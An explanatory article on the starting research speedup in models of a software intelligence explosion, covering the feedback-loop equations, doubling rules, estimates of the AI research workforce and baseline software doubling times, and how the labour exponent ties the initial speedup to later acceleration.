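# The starting research speedup at full automation in models of a software intelligence explosion

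## The software feedback loop and where the starting speedup enters it

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Software here means everything that makes AI better apart from more hardware: algorithms, training data, training methods, and the tools that developers build around a finished model. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. More recent attempts to quantify the idea borrow equations that economists use to describe how research turns into technology.

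Some of these models begin at full automation, the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. Software progress should then jump, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones, and each might think much faster than a person. The starting speedup, written f, is the pace of software progress just after full automation divided by the recent pace. If software doubled every three months before and doubles every month afterwards, f is 3. A forecaster has to choose f before such a model can produce any dates, and nobody can measure it yet. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic, according to which AI did 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 while people supervised it only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. Full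 automation therefore still lies ahead, though they think it could plausibly come within a few years.

### The loop, and why the models hold hardware fixed

Human researchers do most of the work of improving AI today, so a better AI system adds only modestly to the effort that goes into its successor. Under full automation, AI systems do the research, so better software supplies more research labour, which improves the software further. For example, an improvement that lets the same chips run twice as many AI systems doubles the labour available for finding the next improvement.

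The opposing force is that software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the two forces in a toy model. It starts with one AI researcher that runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its computational efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed then keeps growing by half each time, every doubling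 takes 75% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to eight months, at which point the model gives infinite efficiency and no longer describes anything real. The boundary between the two cases is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

The models hold hardware fixed partly to isolate this loop and partly because hardware takes longer to improve. As Chan and colleagues point out, a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better or more numerous chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Eth and Davidson add a policy reason. Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, and they would miss much of the danger if software alone could produce a lot of progress. Nobody expects hardware to stay fixed, and the forecasts are conservative in this respect because any growth in hardware would add to the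 progress they predict.

### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn the loop into three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = dS$$

S is the level of AI software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is the total research input, which combines L, the cognitive labour of the researchers, and C, the computing power available for experiments. C stays constant. The constants a, b, c and d convert between units and matter a good deal for f.

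The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.5, doubling labour with compute fixed multiplies research input by only 1.41, because twice as many researchers share the same machines. The exponent λ accounts for the penalty for working in parallel, which arises because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. At their central value of 0.6, doubling research input multiplies the pace of research by only about 1.5.

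β is the rate at which improvements get harder to find. If β were zero, a given research effort would improve software by the same percentage each month for ever. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 0.25, every doubling of software cuts the percentage improvement that a given effort buys by about 16%.

The third equation closes the loop by making research labour proportional to the level of software. This holds more or less by definition, because Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when the improvement is as useful for AI research as running twice as many AI copies on the same hardware. Efficiency gains fit this definition directly, but converting a gain in intelligence requires someone to judge how many extra copies of the old system the smarter one is worth. Davidson and Houlden admit that their conversion is speculative.

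Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the law to a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones, in which λ reflects researchers duplicating each other's work and β reflects new ideas getting harder to find. Jones relied on a growing human population to keep technology advancing, whereas in the AI version, better software enlarges the research workforce. Ord also objects that the equations treat this feedback as instantaneous, with each improvement adding to the workforce as soon as it appears. A real loop has a generation time, the time from using an AI system for research to having its successor.

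### From the law to a rule about doublings

Put L = dS into the formula for R, put R into the first equation, and divide by S. What remains is the growth rate of software, g:

$$g = \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = K\,S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}, \qquad K = a\,(bd)^{\lambda\alpha}(cC)^{\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

Because C does not change, K is constant. If we treat g as constant over each doubling, software takes ln 2 / g to double. This overstates the true time by about 2% at the central values, but the ratio between successive doubling times is exact. When S doubles, g changes by a factor of $2^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda\alpha}$ times as long as the last.

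Davidson and Houlden then replace the three exponents with two combinations of them:

$$p = \lambda\alpha, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta}$$

It follows that β = p/r, so β − λα = p/r − p, and the rule becomes:

$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time} \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

The labour exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour instantly doubles. The returns to software research, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour, meaning all the work done on the problem so far, doubles. This equals λα/β because, for software to grow at a steady rate, labour must rise just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. $L^{\lambda\alpha}$ then grows at the same rate as $S^{\beta}$, so each doubling of labour goes with λα/β doublings of software. One can estimate r from history by dividing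 the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

Whether progress speeds up depends on r alone. When r is above 1, the exponent in the rule is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, each takes more. The size of the change depends on both r and p. The effect of p is easy to miss when comparing papers, because Eth and Davidson ignore the penalty for parallel work in their worked cases. In those cases, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last with r at 0.7 and 63% as long with r at 3, as the rule gives for p = 1. With p at 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden, the same two values of r give smaller changes, with each doubling taking 9% longer than the last and 87% as long, respectively.

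Ord uses the letter r differently from Davidson and Houlden. His r is the whole exponent on the level of technology, which is 1 + λ − β in his version. Davidson and Houlden's central values give an r of 1.2 in their notation and 1.05 in his. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, but they are not interchangeable in formulas.

### Running the model forward

The rule makes the simulation very short. The computer keeps track of four numbers (the level of software, the time elapsed, the current doubling time and the current r) and repeats four lines:

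```
software       = 2 × software
time           = time + doubling_time
doubling_time  = doubling_time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))
r              = r − r_start / N
```

The last line is there because software cannot improve forever. If r stayed above 1, the level of software would become infinite in finite time, as in the toy model. Davidson and Houlden therefore set an effective limit, beyond which software on fixed hardware can improve no further. N is the number of doublings between the start and that limit. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, so r falls to half its starting value after N/2 doublings and to zero at the limit. The linear decline is a guess, and they say it could be badly wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse long before the limit or hold up until software has nearly reached it.

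A user of the model has to supply four inputs. Davidson and Houlden draw each from a range:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speedup, f | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research at the start, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to the limit is probably the least certain of these. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI to automate research fully will take about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that a human's learning up to age thirty takes about 10²⁴, so training could become some ten thousand times more efficient before it matched a person. They allow a factor of a hundred to a million for that gap, and a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion for improving on the brain, for example through better-chosen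 data and learning rules free of biological constraints. Together, the two factors give six to sixteen powers of ten, each of which they count as a year of recent AI progress. Davidson later agreed, in the online discussion of *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, that the true uncertainty is much wider and that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. To get N, the model counts four doublings a year, so the median distance is 44 doublings.

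The starting speedup comes in before the first pass through the loop, when the program needs an initial doubling time:

$$\text{first doubling time} = \frac{\text{recent doubling time}}{f}$$

Davidson and Houlden take the recent software doubling time to be three months. With a starting speedup of f = 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. At the ends of their range, it takes about six and a half weeks (f = 2) or just under three days (f = 32).

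With the median inputs, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The rule multiplies that by $2^{0.3(1/1.2-1)}$, which is 0.966, so the second takes 11.0 days. By then r has fallen from 1.2 to about 1.17, which brings the next multiplier a little closer to 1, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. The calculation does not use f after the first doubling.

### Why the equations leave f open

The doubling rule depends on λ, α and β, through p and r, but not on the constants a, b, c and d, which cancel when one doubling time is divided by the next. Those constants appear only in K, which sets the absolute speed. Two explosions with the same exponents and limit but different values of K pass through the same levels of software, and the one with the larger K does so faster. Doubling f halves every calendar interval and doubles the peak pace.

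The exponents don't determine K, so Davidson and Houlden set it using the growth rate of software at the start of the simulation, which is the recent rate times f. The simulation starts in the future, so the modeller has to assume this growth rate.

The starting speedup f can be estimated from today's data, because human researchers already produce software progress at a known rate and the first two equations apply to them as well. The estimate requires two things that the law of motion does not provide. The first is the amount of labour AI supplies on the first day, which the constant d encodes (Davidson and Houlden stipulate thirty copies per human researcher, each thinking thirty times as fast). The second is the assumption that exponents chosen for ordinary growth in research effort still hold when labour increases by a factor of hundreds. Davidson and Houlden treat the resulting figure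 as one estimate among several and choose f by judgement.

A model that never mentions f still implies a value for it. Chan and colleagues use the same law without the compute term. They take values of λ and β from historical estimates, which make each doubling 76% as long as the last. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate for training efficiency, so f is implicitly 1. The pace becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, entirely because of the feedback loop. An f of 1 is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, since companies now employ thousands. If the same curve started with an f of 8, the nine doublings that fill those 17 months would take about two months.

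Eth and Davidson mainly ask whether progress would accelerate at all. Using data on past progress in AI and other algorithms, they argue that r is probably above 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and that a software intelligence explosion is therefore plausible. The starting pace doesn't affect that question. Their toy model starts with a doubling that takes two months, while their graph of the first year starts with one that takes one month. They chose the one-month figure largely for illustration and note that none of their conclusions depend on it. The one-month figure still implies an f of 3, because they roughly estimate that software has recently been doubling every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency.

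### The jump and what follows it

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the initial speed-up from the acceleration that may follow it, and both from the peak rate and the eventual plateau. In the model, f corresponds to the initial speed-up, r (with p) to the acceleration, and the combined effect of all the inputs to the peak and plateau. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill measure the initial speed-up against the last stretch of human-driven progress, whereas Davidson and Houlden measure f against 2020 to 2024. The two baselines are the same only if AI has not already sped up progress in between.

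A small calculation shows how the jump and the feedback divide the work. Take f = 8, so that the first doubling lasts 11.4 days, set p to 0.3, and for simplicity leave out the decline in r:

| r | Each doubling, relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 109% | 12.5 days | 25 days | 176 days |
| 1 | 100% | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 114 days |
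| 3 | 87% | 9.9 days | 3.3 days | 66 days |

At the recent pace, ten doublings take thirty months. All three cases take much less time, including the one in which progress slows from the first day. They are hard to tell apart over the first month or so, because nearly all the speed still comes from f and the effect of the returns takes several doublings to show. A large starting speedup also takes a long time to wear off. With r at 0.7, software has to double about 23 times before its pace falls back to its level before full automation. This takes a little over two years and covers almost six years' worth of software progress at the old rate.

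## Defining full automation, counting the AI workforce and fixing the recent pace

The f of 8 in the worked examples is a ratio, so it describes a definite speed only once a forecaster has specified what it compares. The forecaster must decide how much research labour full automation adds, and estimate how many AI researchers a company could run and how fast software was improving beforehand. Researchers have made these choices differently, so two forecasts can use the same f but describe quite different speeds.

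### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Full automation could involve very different amounts of research labour. Davidson and Houlden point out that a company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI system, which would hardly increase research labour, or with a million much better ones. They therefore stipulate that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900.

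They mean this as a measure of usefulness. Real AI systems will be much better than people at some parts of research and worse at others, so a system meets the definition if it affects the pace of AI progress as much as 30 fast copies of every researcher would. "Equally capable" refers to the average researcher in the company. An AI that matched the best one would be far more useful. Davidson and Houlden place their system well below the "superhuman AI researcher" of the 2025 scenario forecast *AI 2027*. They think it is closer to that forecast's "superhuman coder", which programs as well as the top humans but has weaker judgement about which research to pursue.

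The scenario predates the model. In March 2024, interviewers from the organisation where Davidson works put it to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They told the researchers that the company's hardware would keep growing at its usual rate and that the copies would run on separate, extra hardware. Davidson and Houlden kept the 30 copies and the 30-fold speed but held hardware fixed, a difference that matters when applying the interview answers to the model.

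Other multiples of labour would also count as full automation. Davidson and Houlden consider definitions from weak, with 10 times the labour, to strong, with 100,000 times, and note that AI will pass through the whole range as it improves. With the weak definition, the simulation starts with a small speedup, and progress takes perhaps several years to become fast. The model leaves out the chips companies would add during those years, so the real explosion would speed up much sooner than forecast. With the strong definition, AI could only have become that useful through a lot of rapid software progress, so much of the explosion would be over before the simulation began.

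The model's equations indicate roughly how much the strong definition leaves out. Labour is proportional to software, so going from 900 times the labour to 100,000 times takes about 6.8 doublings of software. With the median inputs, those doublings take about ten weeks and amount to about twenty months of software progress at the recent pace. Over the same period, the returns parameter r falls from 1.2 to about 1.01. A forecaster who adopted the strong definition but kept r at 1.2 would leave out those ten weeks and then overstate the returns to software research.

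Going from 10 times the labour to 900 takes about 6.5 doublings, so 900 is close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Davidson and Houlden describe it as a balance between the two problems, but they care more about using one definition throughout than about the particular number, because the starting speedup, the returns and the distance to the effective limit all have to describe the same moment.

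### How many AI researchers the hardware could run

A definition can stipulate any amount of labour, but the company has to have enough chips to supply it. Davidson and Houlden check this with a short calculation. They suppose that the company runs its AI researchers on as much hardware as it used to train them, which they put at 10²¹ FLOP per second. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic on a chip.) Hardware of this size would take about four months to complete their assumed training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. They take the human brain to do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and they assume that the AI gets as much research out of each operation as a brain does:

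$$\frac{10^{21}\ \text{FLOP per second}}{10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second per human}} = 10^{6}\ \text{human equivalents}$$

A company with 1,000 human researchers would then have about 1,000 human equivalents for each of them, close to the 900 that come from 30 copies at 30 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden chose to assume brain-like efficiency because it matches their definition, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation also gives only the product of the number of copies and their speed. If running a copy faster takes proportionally more computation, the same chips could support 900 copies at human speed or 10 copies at 90 times human speed. The ratio also depends on the size of the human workforce. With 5,000 researchers, which would fit Chan and colleagues' remark that the leading companies employ thousands, a million human equivalents would be only 200 times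 the labour.

Chan and colleagues reach a much larger workforce without mentioning the brain. They count tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware for running models to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. For the work of one researcher in one day they use 5 × 10⁵ tokens, which is how much models wrote on average, in runs of up to eight hours, on a benchmark of AI research tasks:

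$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5\times10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2\times10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

They allow the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The central figure of 20 million is 20,000 times the labour of 1,000 human researchers, and the top of the range goes beyond Davidson and Houlden's strong definition.

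The method comes from Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), whose article for the research institute Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, applies both methods to the same hardware. They estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day after allowing for the chips' low utilisation. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that supports between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gives about 20 trillion, and they settle on a median of 19 trillion.

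They convert tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. The second uses data from the evaluation organisation METR, which show that OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

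Dividing the same 10²⁵ FLOP a day by the computation of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times fewer, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is closer to 60 or 70. A factor of 500 would fit the tens of millions of workers in the article's subtitle. Either way, most of the disagreement comes from the method of counting.

| Estimate | Supply | Cost of one human equivalent | Workforce | Per human researcher, if there are 1,000 |
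|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, brain method | 10²⁵ FLOP a day | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 100,000 | 100 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 10²¹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Epoch AI, token method | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million | 7,000 |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens a day | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million | 20,000 |

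The methods diverge because they assume very different amounts of computation per worker. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs nearly 10²⁰ FLOP in a day. Half a million tokens take between 5 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at Epoch's rates, which is 300 to 1,700 times less. A factor of three arises because the brain method counts 24 hours of computation and the token method counts an eight-hour working day. The rest reflects a real disagreement about how much computation research takes.

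The twentyfold gap between Davidson and Houlden's workforce and that of Chan and colleagues understates this disagreement. Davidson and Houlden assume nearly nine times as much running hardware as Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2025. If Chan and colleagues had assumed that much, they would have estimated about 170 million researchers.

Neither method measures how much computation it would take to run an AI that can do all of AI research. Token counts come from systems that can't yet do it. Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that an expert-level system would need about as much computation as today's, but it might well need more, either because the model is larger or because hard problems take longer chains of reasoning. Their 500,000 tokens are also an average over benchmark runs, not the number needed for work as good as a human's. The brain method avoids extrapolating from today's systems,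 but its 10¹⁵ is very uncertain, and there is no particular reason for an AI to need as much computation as a brain. On balance, token counts seem the better guide because they come from existing systems, and judging by them, 900 times the labour is more likely too low than too high.

Every estimate in the table assumes that all the hardware that runs AIs is used for research, although companies like OpenAI use most of it to serve customers. The estimates also don't specify how fast each AI thinks, which matters because in Davidson and Houlden's model, making AIs think thirty times faster speeds up progress more than running thirty times as many copies.

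A larger workforce doesn't make Davidson and Houlden's definition wrong, because the definition sets a starting point and isn't a forecast of when a company will reach it. If the first AI able to do all of AI research arrived with 20,000 times the labour, the company would already be more than four software doublings past that point. With diminishing returns to labour, the effect on f would be much smaller than the difference in headcount.

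### How fast software was improving beforehand

Davidson and Houlden derive their recent doubling time of three months by making two adjustments to Epoch AI's measurement of training efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Epoch AI, 2024) found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Davidson and Houlden quote the halving time as eight or nine months.

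That figure covers only pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers also improve models afterwards through fine-tuning (further training on selected data), better prompts, and scaffolding (the tools and programs that surround a model). Davidson and Houlden shorten the doubling time to six months to account for these later improvements, but give no calculation for the size of the adjustment.

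The remaining step, from six months to three, converts training efficiency into software as the model counts it, in equivalent copies. A doubling of training efficiency is worth more than a doubling of copies, because the company can use the saving to train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model does more research per unit of running hardware. The resulting model also needs less compute to run, by a factor of √2, which counts as half a doubling of copies. Davidson and Houlden cite estimates for the whole effect of about 1.7 doublings, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. They settle on two, so six months per doubling of training efficiency become three months per doubling of software. With 1.7 the result would be three and a half months, and with 2.5 a little under two and a half. Epoch's original measurement adds more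 uncertainty, since its interval of 5 to 14 months becomes roughly two to five months after the same two steps.

Chan and colleagues start from a more recent measurement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then modelled capability as

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where F is the computation used in training, k is the capability gained from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two effects, they estimated k from families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share a training recipe and differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

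$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

a year. That corresponds to a doubling of efficiency about every four and a half months, which is the figure Chan and colleagues use.

The estimate depends heavily on which LLaMA family supplies k, and the annual gain ranges from 1 to 50 times once statistical uncertainty is included. The two older families give gains of four or five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months, while LLaMA 3.1 gives twenty times a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. Without it, their estimate would be close to Davidson and Houlden's doubling time of six months. They also calculated the trend for the models with the best algorithms at each date, rather than the most capable models, and found a gain of about nine times a year, or a doubling in just under four months.

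Other measurements vary even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of training or algorithmic efficiency that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a halving time of 2 months, or 2.9 months using the median across capability levels. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation that later models need to match an earlier model's capability. If the earlier model reached that capability mainly by using a lot of hardware, part of the measured gain reflects its inefficiency. This makes the figure a doubtful basis for f, because AI researchers at the frontier have no earlier model to catch up with.

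Prices bear more directly on how many copies a company can run. According to a September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, halving about every three and a quarter months. Cheaper chips account for some of that, so software alone must have improved more slowly than prices fell.

### The same f on different bases

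Because f divides the recent doubling time, the choice of base carries straight through to the forecast:

| Recent doubling time | What doubles | First doubling at f = 8 | f needed for a first doubling of 11.4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Davidson and Houlden) | Software, in units of parallel copies | 11.4 days | 8 |
| 4.5 months (Chan and colleagues) | Training efficiency | 17 days | 12 |
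| 6 months (Davidson and Houlden) | Training efficiency, with later enhancements | 23 days | 16 |
| 8 months (Epoch AI) | Training efficiency, pretraining only | 30 days | 21 |

Some of these differences are only in the units. The three-month and six-month rows describe the same history, and at f = 8 they describe the same speed, since training efficiency doubling every 23 days is equivalent to software doubling twice in that time. The 4.5 months of Chan and colleagues can be slower or faster than Davidson and Houlden's three-month base, depending on the conversion. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable, and this makes their base 50% longer than Davidson and Houlden's. If each doubling of training efficiency instead gave two doublings of copies, as Davidson and Houlden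 think, software would have been doubling every 2.25 months, and an f of 8 would make the first doubling take less than nine days. Comparing values of f from two papers therefore requires knowing both the doubling time and what is doubling.

The base pace also depends on the period chosen. Davidson and Houlden use 2020 to 2024, and progress seems to have sped up since. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to their capability scores, the slope nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That ratio of 1.95 is just below the factor of two they had set for detecting an acceleration, and the same procedure wrongly detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before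 answering) improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. If the pace of software progress has also doubled, the model's median f of 8 relative to 2020–2024 would be an f of 4 relative to the present.

Hardware growth complicates the base in the other direction, because all the measured rates come from years in which researchers had more chips every year, and some algorithms only help at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that with training computation held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight. Even that slower progress came almost entirely from one change, the move to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The exact number is only a rough guide, since Davidson and Houlden have in mind a training run ten billion times larger. Still, it suggests that human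 researchers with fixed hardware would have improved software more slowly than they did. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of r for this reason but leave the three-month base unchanged, so any slowdown at the start would have to be reflected in a lower f.

### From software progress to overall progress

People usually experience AI progress as a whole, without separating software from hardware, so forecasts often give overall speedups. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more hardware. More generally, if s is software's share of recent progress and h is the pace of hardware growth relative to its recent pace, then

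$$\text{overall speedup} = s f + (1-s)\,h$$

In their model, s is 0.5, and h is zero because hardware stays fixed, so the overall speedup is f/2. Software must therefore improve ten times faster for overall progress to be five times faster. By the same conversion, ten years of software progress in one year counts as five years of AI progress. Their benchmark of three years of AI progress in one year takes six years of software progress, or 24 software doublings at the recent rate.

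At the median f of 8, overall AI progress initially runs four times faster than before. At the bottom of the range, where f is 2, software progress doubles in speed, but this only makes up for the end of hardware growth, so overall progress continues at its old pace.

The even split is a reasonable assumption. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year and that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units with computation held constant, which makes software's share about 55%. Their range for the contribution of algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths. On fixed hardware, an f of 8 would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast if the share is a fifth, and more than seven times as fast if it is nine tenths.

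The formula also shows a small error in how Davidson and Houlden use the interviews. They double the researchers' estimates of overall speedup to get a software speedup, which is correct if hardware is fixed. But the interviewers had told the researchers that hardware would keep growing as before, so h is 1. An estimated overall speedup of 5 then implies a software speedup of 9 instead of 10. With an even split, the correction is always 1, so it hardly matters for a researcher who expects a large speedup. For one who expects overall progress to double, the implied f falls from 4 to 3.

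## Converting extra research labour into faster progress

Multiplying research labour by 900 makes software improve less than 900 times as fast. The speedup depends on the parallel-work penalty λ, the weight of labour α, and how these two exponents enter the formula.

### Copies and thinking speed

Davidson and Houlden treat the number of copies and their speed as separate changes. If n is the number of copies per human researcher and v is their thinking speed relative to a person, their calculation amounts to

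$$f = \left(v\,n^{\lambda}\right)^{\alpha} = n^{\lambda\alpha}\times v^{\alpha}$$

The level of software and the stock of experiment hardware cancel out of the speedup because neither changes on the day AI takes over the research. At the central values of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, having thirty times as many copies multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking thirty times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they give a starting speedup of about 15.

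The parallel-work penalty λ applies to extra copies but not to extra speed. Two researchers working in parallel may have the same idea, and one may have to wait for the other's result. A single researcher who thinks twice as fast avoids both problems, because she goes through the same sequence of ideas in half the time and knows the outcome of each before starting the next. The parameter α still reduces the gain from speed, because faster thinkers don't get more chips for experiments.

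It follows that the same 900-fold increase in labour can be worth very different amounts, depending on how a company divides it:

| Copies per human researcher | Thinking speed | Starting speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1× | 7.7 |
| 90 | 10× | 12 |
| 30 | 30× | 15 |
| 10 | 90× | 19 |
| 1 | 900× | 30 |

Exempting speed from the penalty entirely is probably too generous. A researcher who thinks thirty times faster still waits just as long for a training run to finish. Suppose she alternates strictly between thinking and waiting, and waiting takes half of her time. Thinking thirty times faster then makes her only 1.9 times as productive. To gain the full factor of 5.5, she could spend no more than about 15% of her time waiting. She can start other projects while an experiment runs, but that is parallel work, to which λ should apply.

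### The simulation's own equation

Davidson and Houlden describe this calculation as using the same model as their simulation, but the two differ. In the simulation's law of motion, λ is an exponent on the whole research input, so it reduces the value of all labour, including labour that comes from faster thinking. Multiplying labour by M multiplies the pace by

$$f = M^{\lambda\alpha} = M^{p}$$

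With M = 900 and p = 0.3, f is 7.7. The two results differ by a factor of 30^0.2, or about two, because only one of them applies λ to the thirtyfold speed.

The units of labour can reconcile them. Davidson and Houlden count software in parallel copies, so their law of motion needs a gain in speed converted into an equally useful increase in copies. At the central values, a thirtyfold gain in speed is as useful as having 30^(1/0.6), or about 290, times as many copies. Thirty copies at thirty times human speed are then worth about 8,700 copies at human speed, and 8,700^0.3 is 15. On this reading, the 900 measures hours of human-speed thinking, and the simulation should use the 8,700. A forecaster who raises a workforce estimate in human equivalents to the power p implicitly assumes that every AI thinks at human speed.

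The gap means that the economic formula supports anything from about 8 to 15 before anyone questions the exponents. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 happens to match the lower figure, though they chose it by judgement, erring on the conservative side. They also say that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ. Its effect depends on which version of the formula one uses:

| λ | f with speed exempt from λ | f with λ on all labour |
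|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

### How the labour exponent ties the start to the acceleration

The labour exponent p sets how strongly the pace of progress responds as labour keeps growing after full automation. It also sets the starting speedup f, through f = 900^p. Over Davidson and Houlden's range for p, the formula gives a starting speedup of 2.8 at p = 0.15, 7.7 at 0.3 and 59 at 0.6. They nevertheless draw f and p separately, so any f between 2 and 32 can occur with any p in the range.

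Some of the resulting combinations make little sense. An f of 32 with a p of 0.15 would require full automation to multiply research labour by about ten billion, while an f of 2 with a p of 0.6 would require only a tripling. Davidson and Houlden's sampling ranges include both combinations, although they define full automation as a 900-fold increase in research labour.

Separate sampling also hides how much p matters. The following table gives the time for the first ten software doublings with r at 1.2, leaving out the decline in r:

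| p | f from 900^p | Ten doublings with that f | Ten doublings with f fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.8 | 305 days | 106 days |
| 0.3 | 7.7 | 102 days | 98 days |
| 0.6 | 59 | 12 days | 85 days |

Davidson and Houlden list p as the less important of their parameters, and the last column shows why. Quadrupling p shortens the ten doublings by only a fifth when f is fixed, but makes them 26 times faster when p also determines f.

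If f simply followed p, half of the draws would fall between about 4 and 18, close to the range of 4 to 16 in Davidson and Houlden's sampling. But about 12% of draws would exceed 32, the highest value they allow, and none would fall below 2.8, where about 12% of theirs do. High values of f would come with high values of p, so the explosions that start fastest would also accelerate fastest. Sampling f and p separately often pairs a fast start with a weak response to further labour, or the reverse, which makes very fast and very slow explosions rarer than they should be.

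The effect is strongest when r is above 1. When r is below 1, a high p gives a faster start but also makes progress slow down sooner, and the two partly cancel. Setting the pace back to its old level gives the number of software doublings before the initial speedup has worn off:

$$\text{doublings} = \frac{\log_2 900}{1/r-1}$$

This expression doesn't contain the labour exponent p, so the number of doublings doesn't depend on p. There are roughly 23 doublings at r = 0.7, but only 6 or 7 at r = 0.4.

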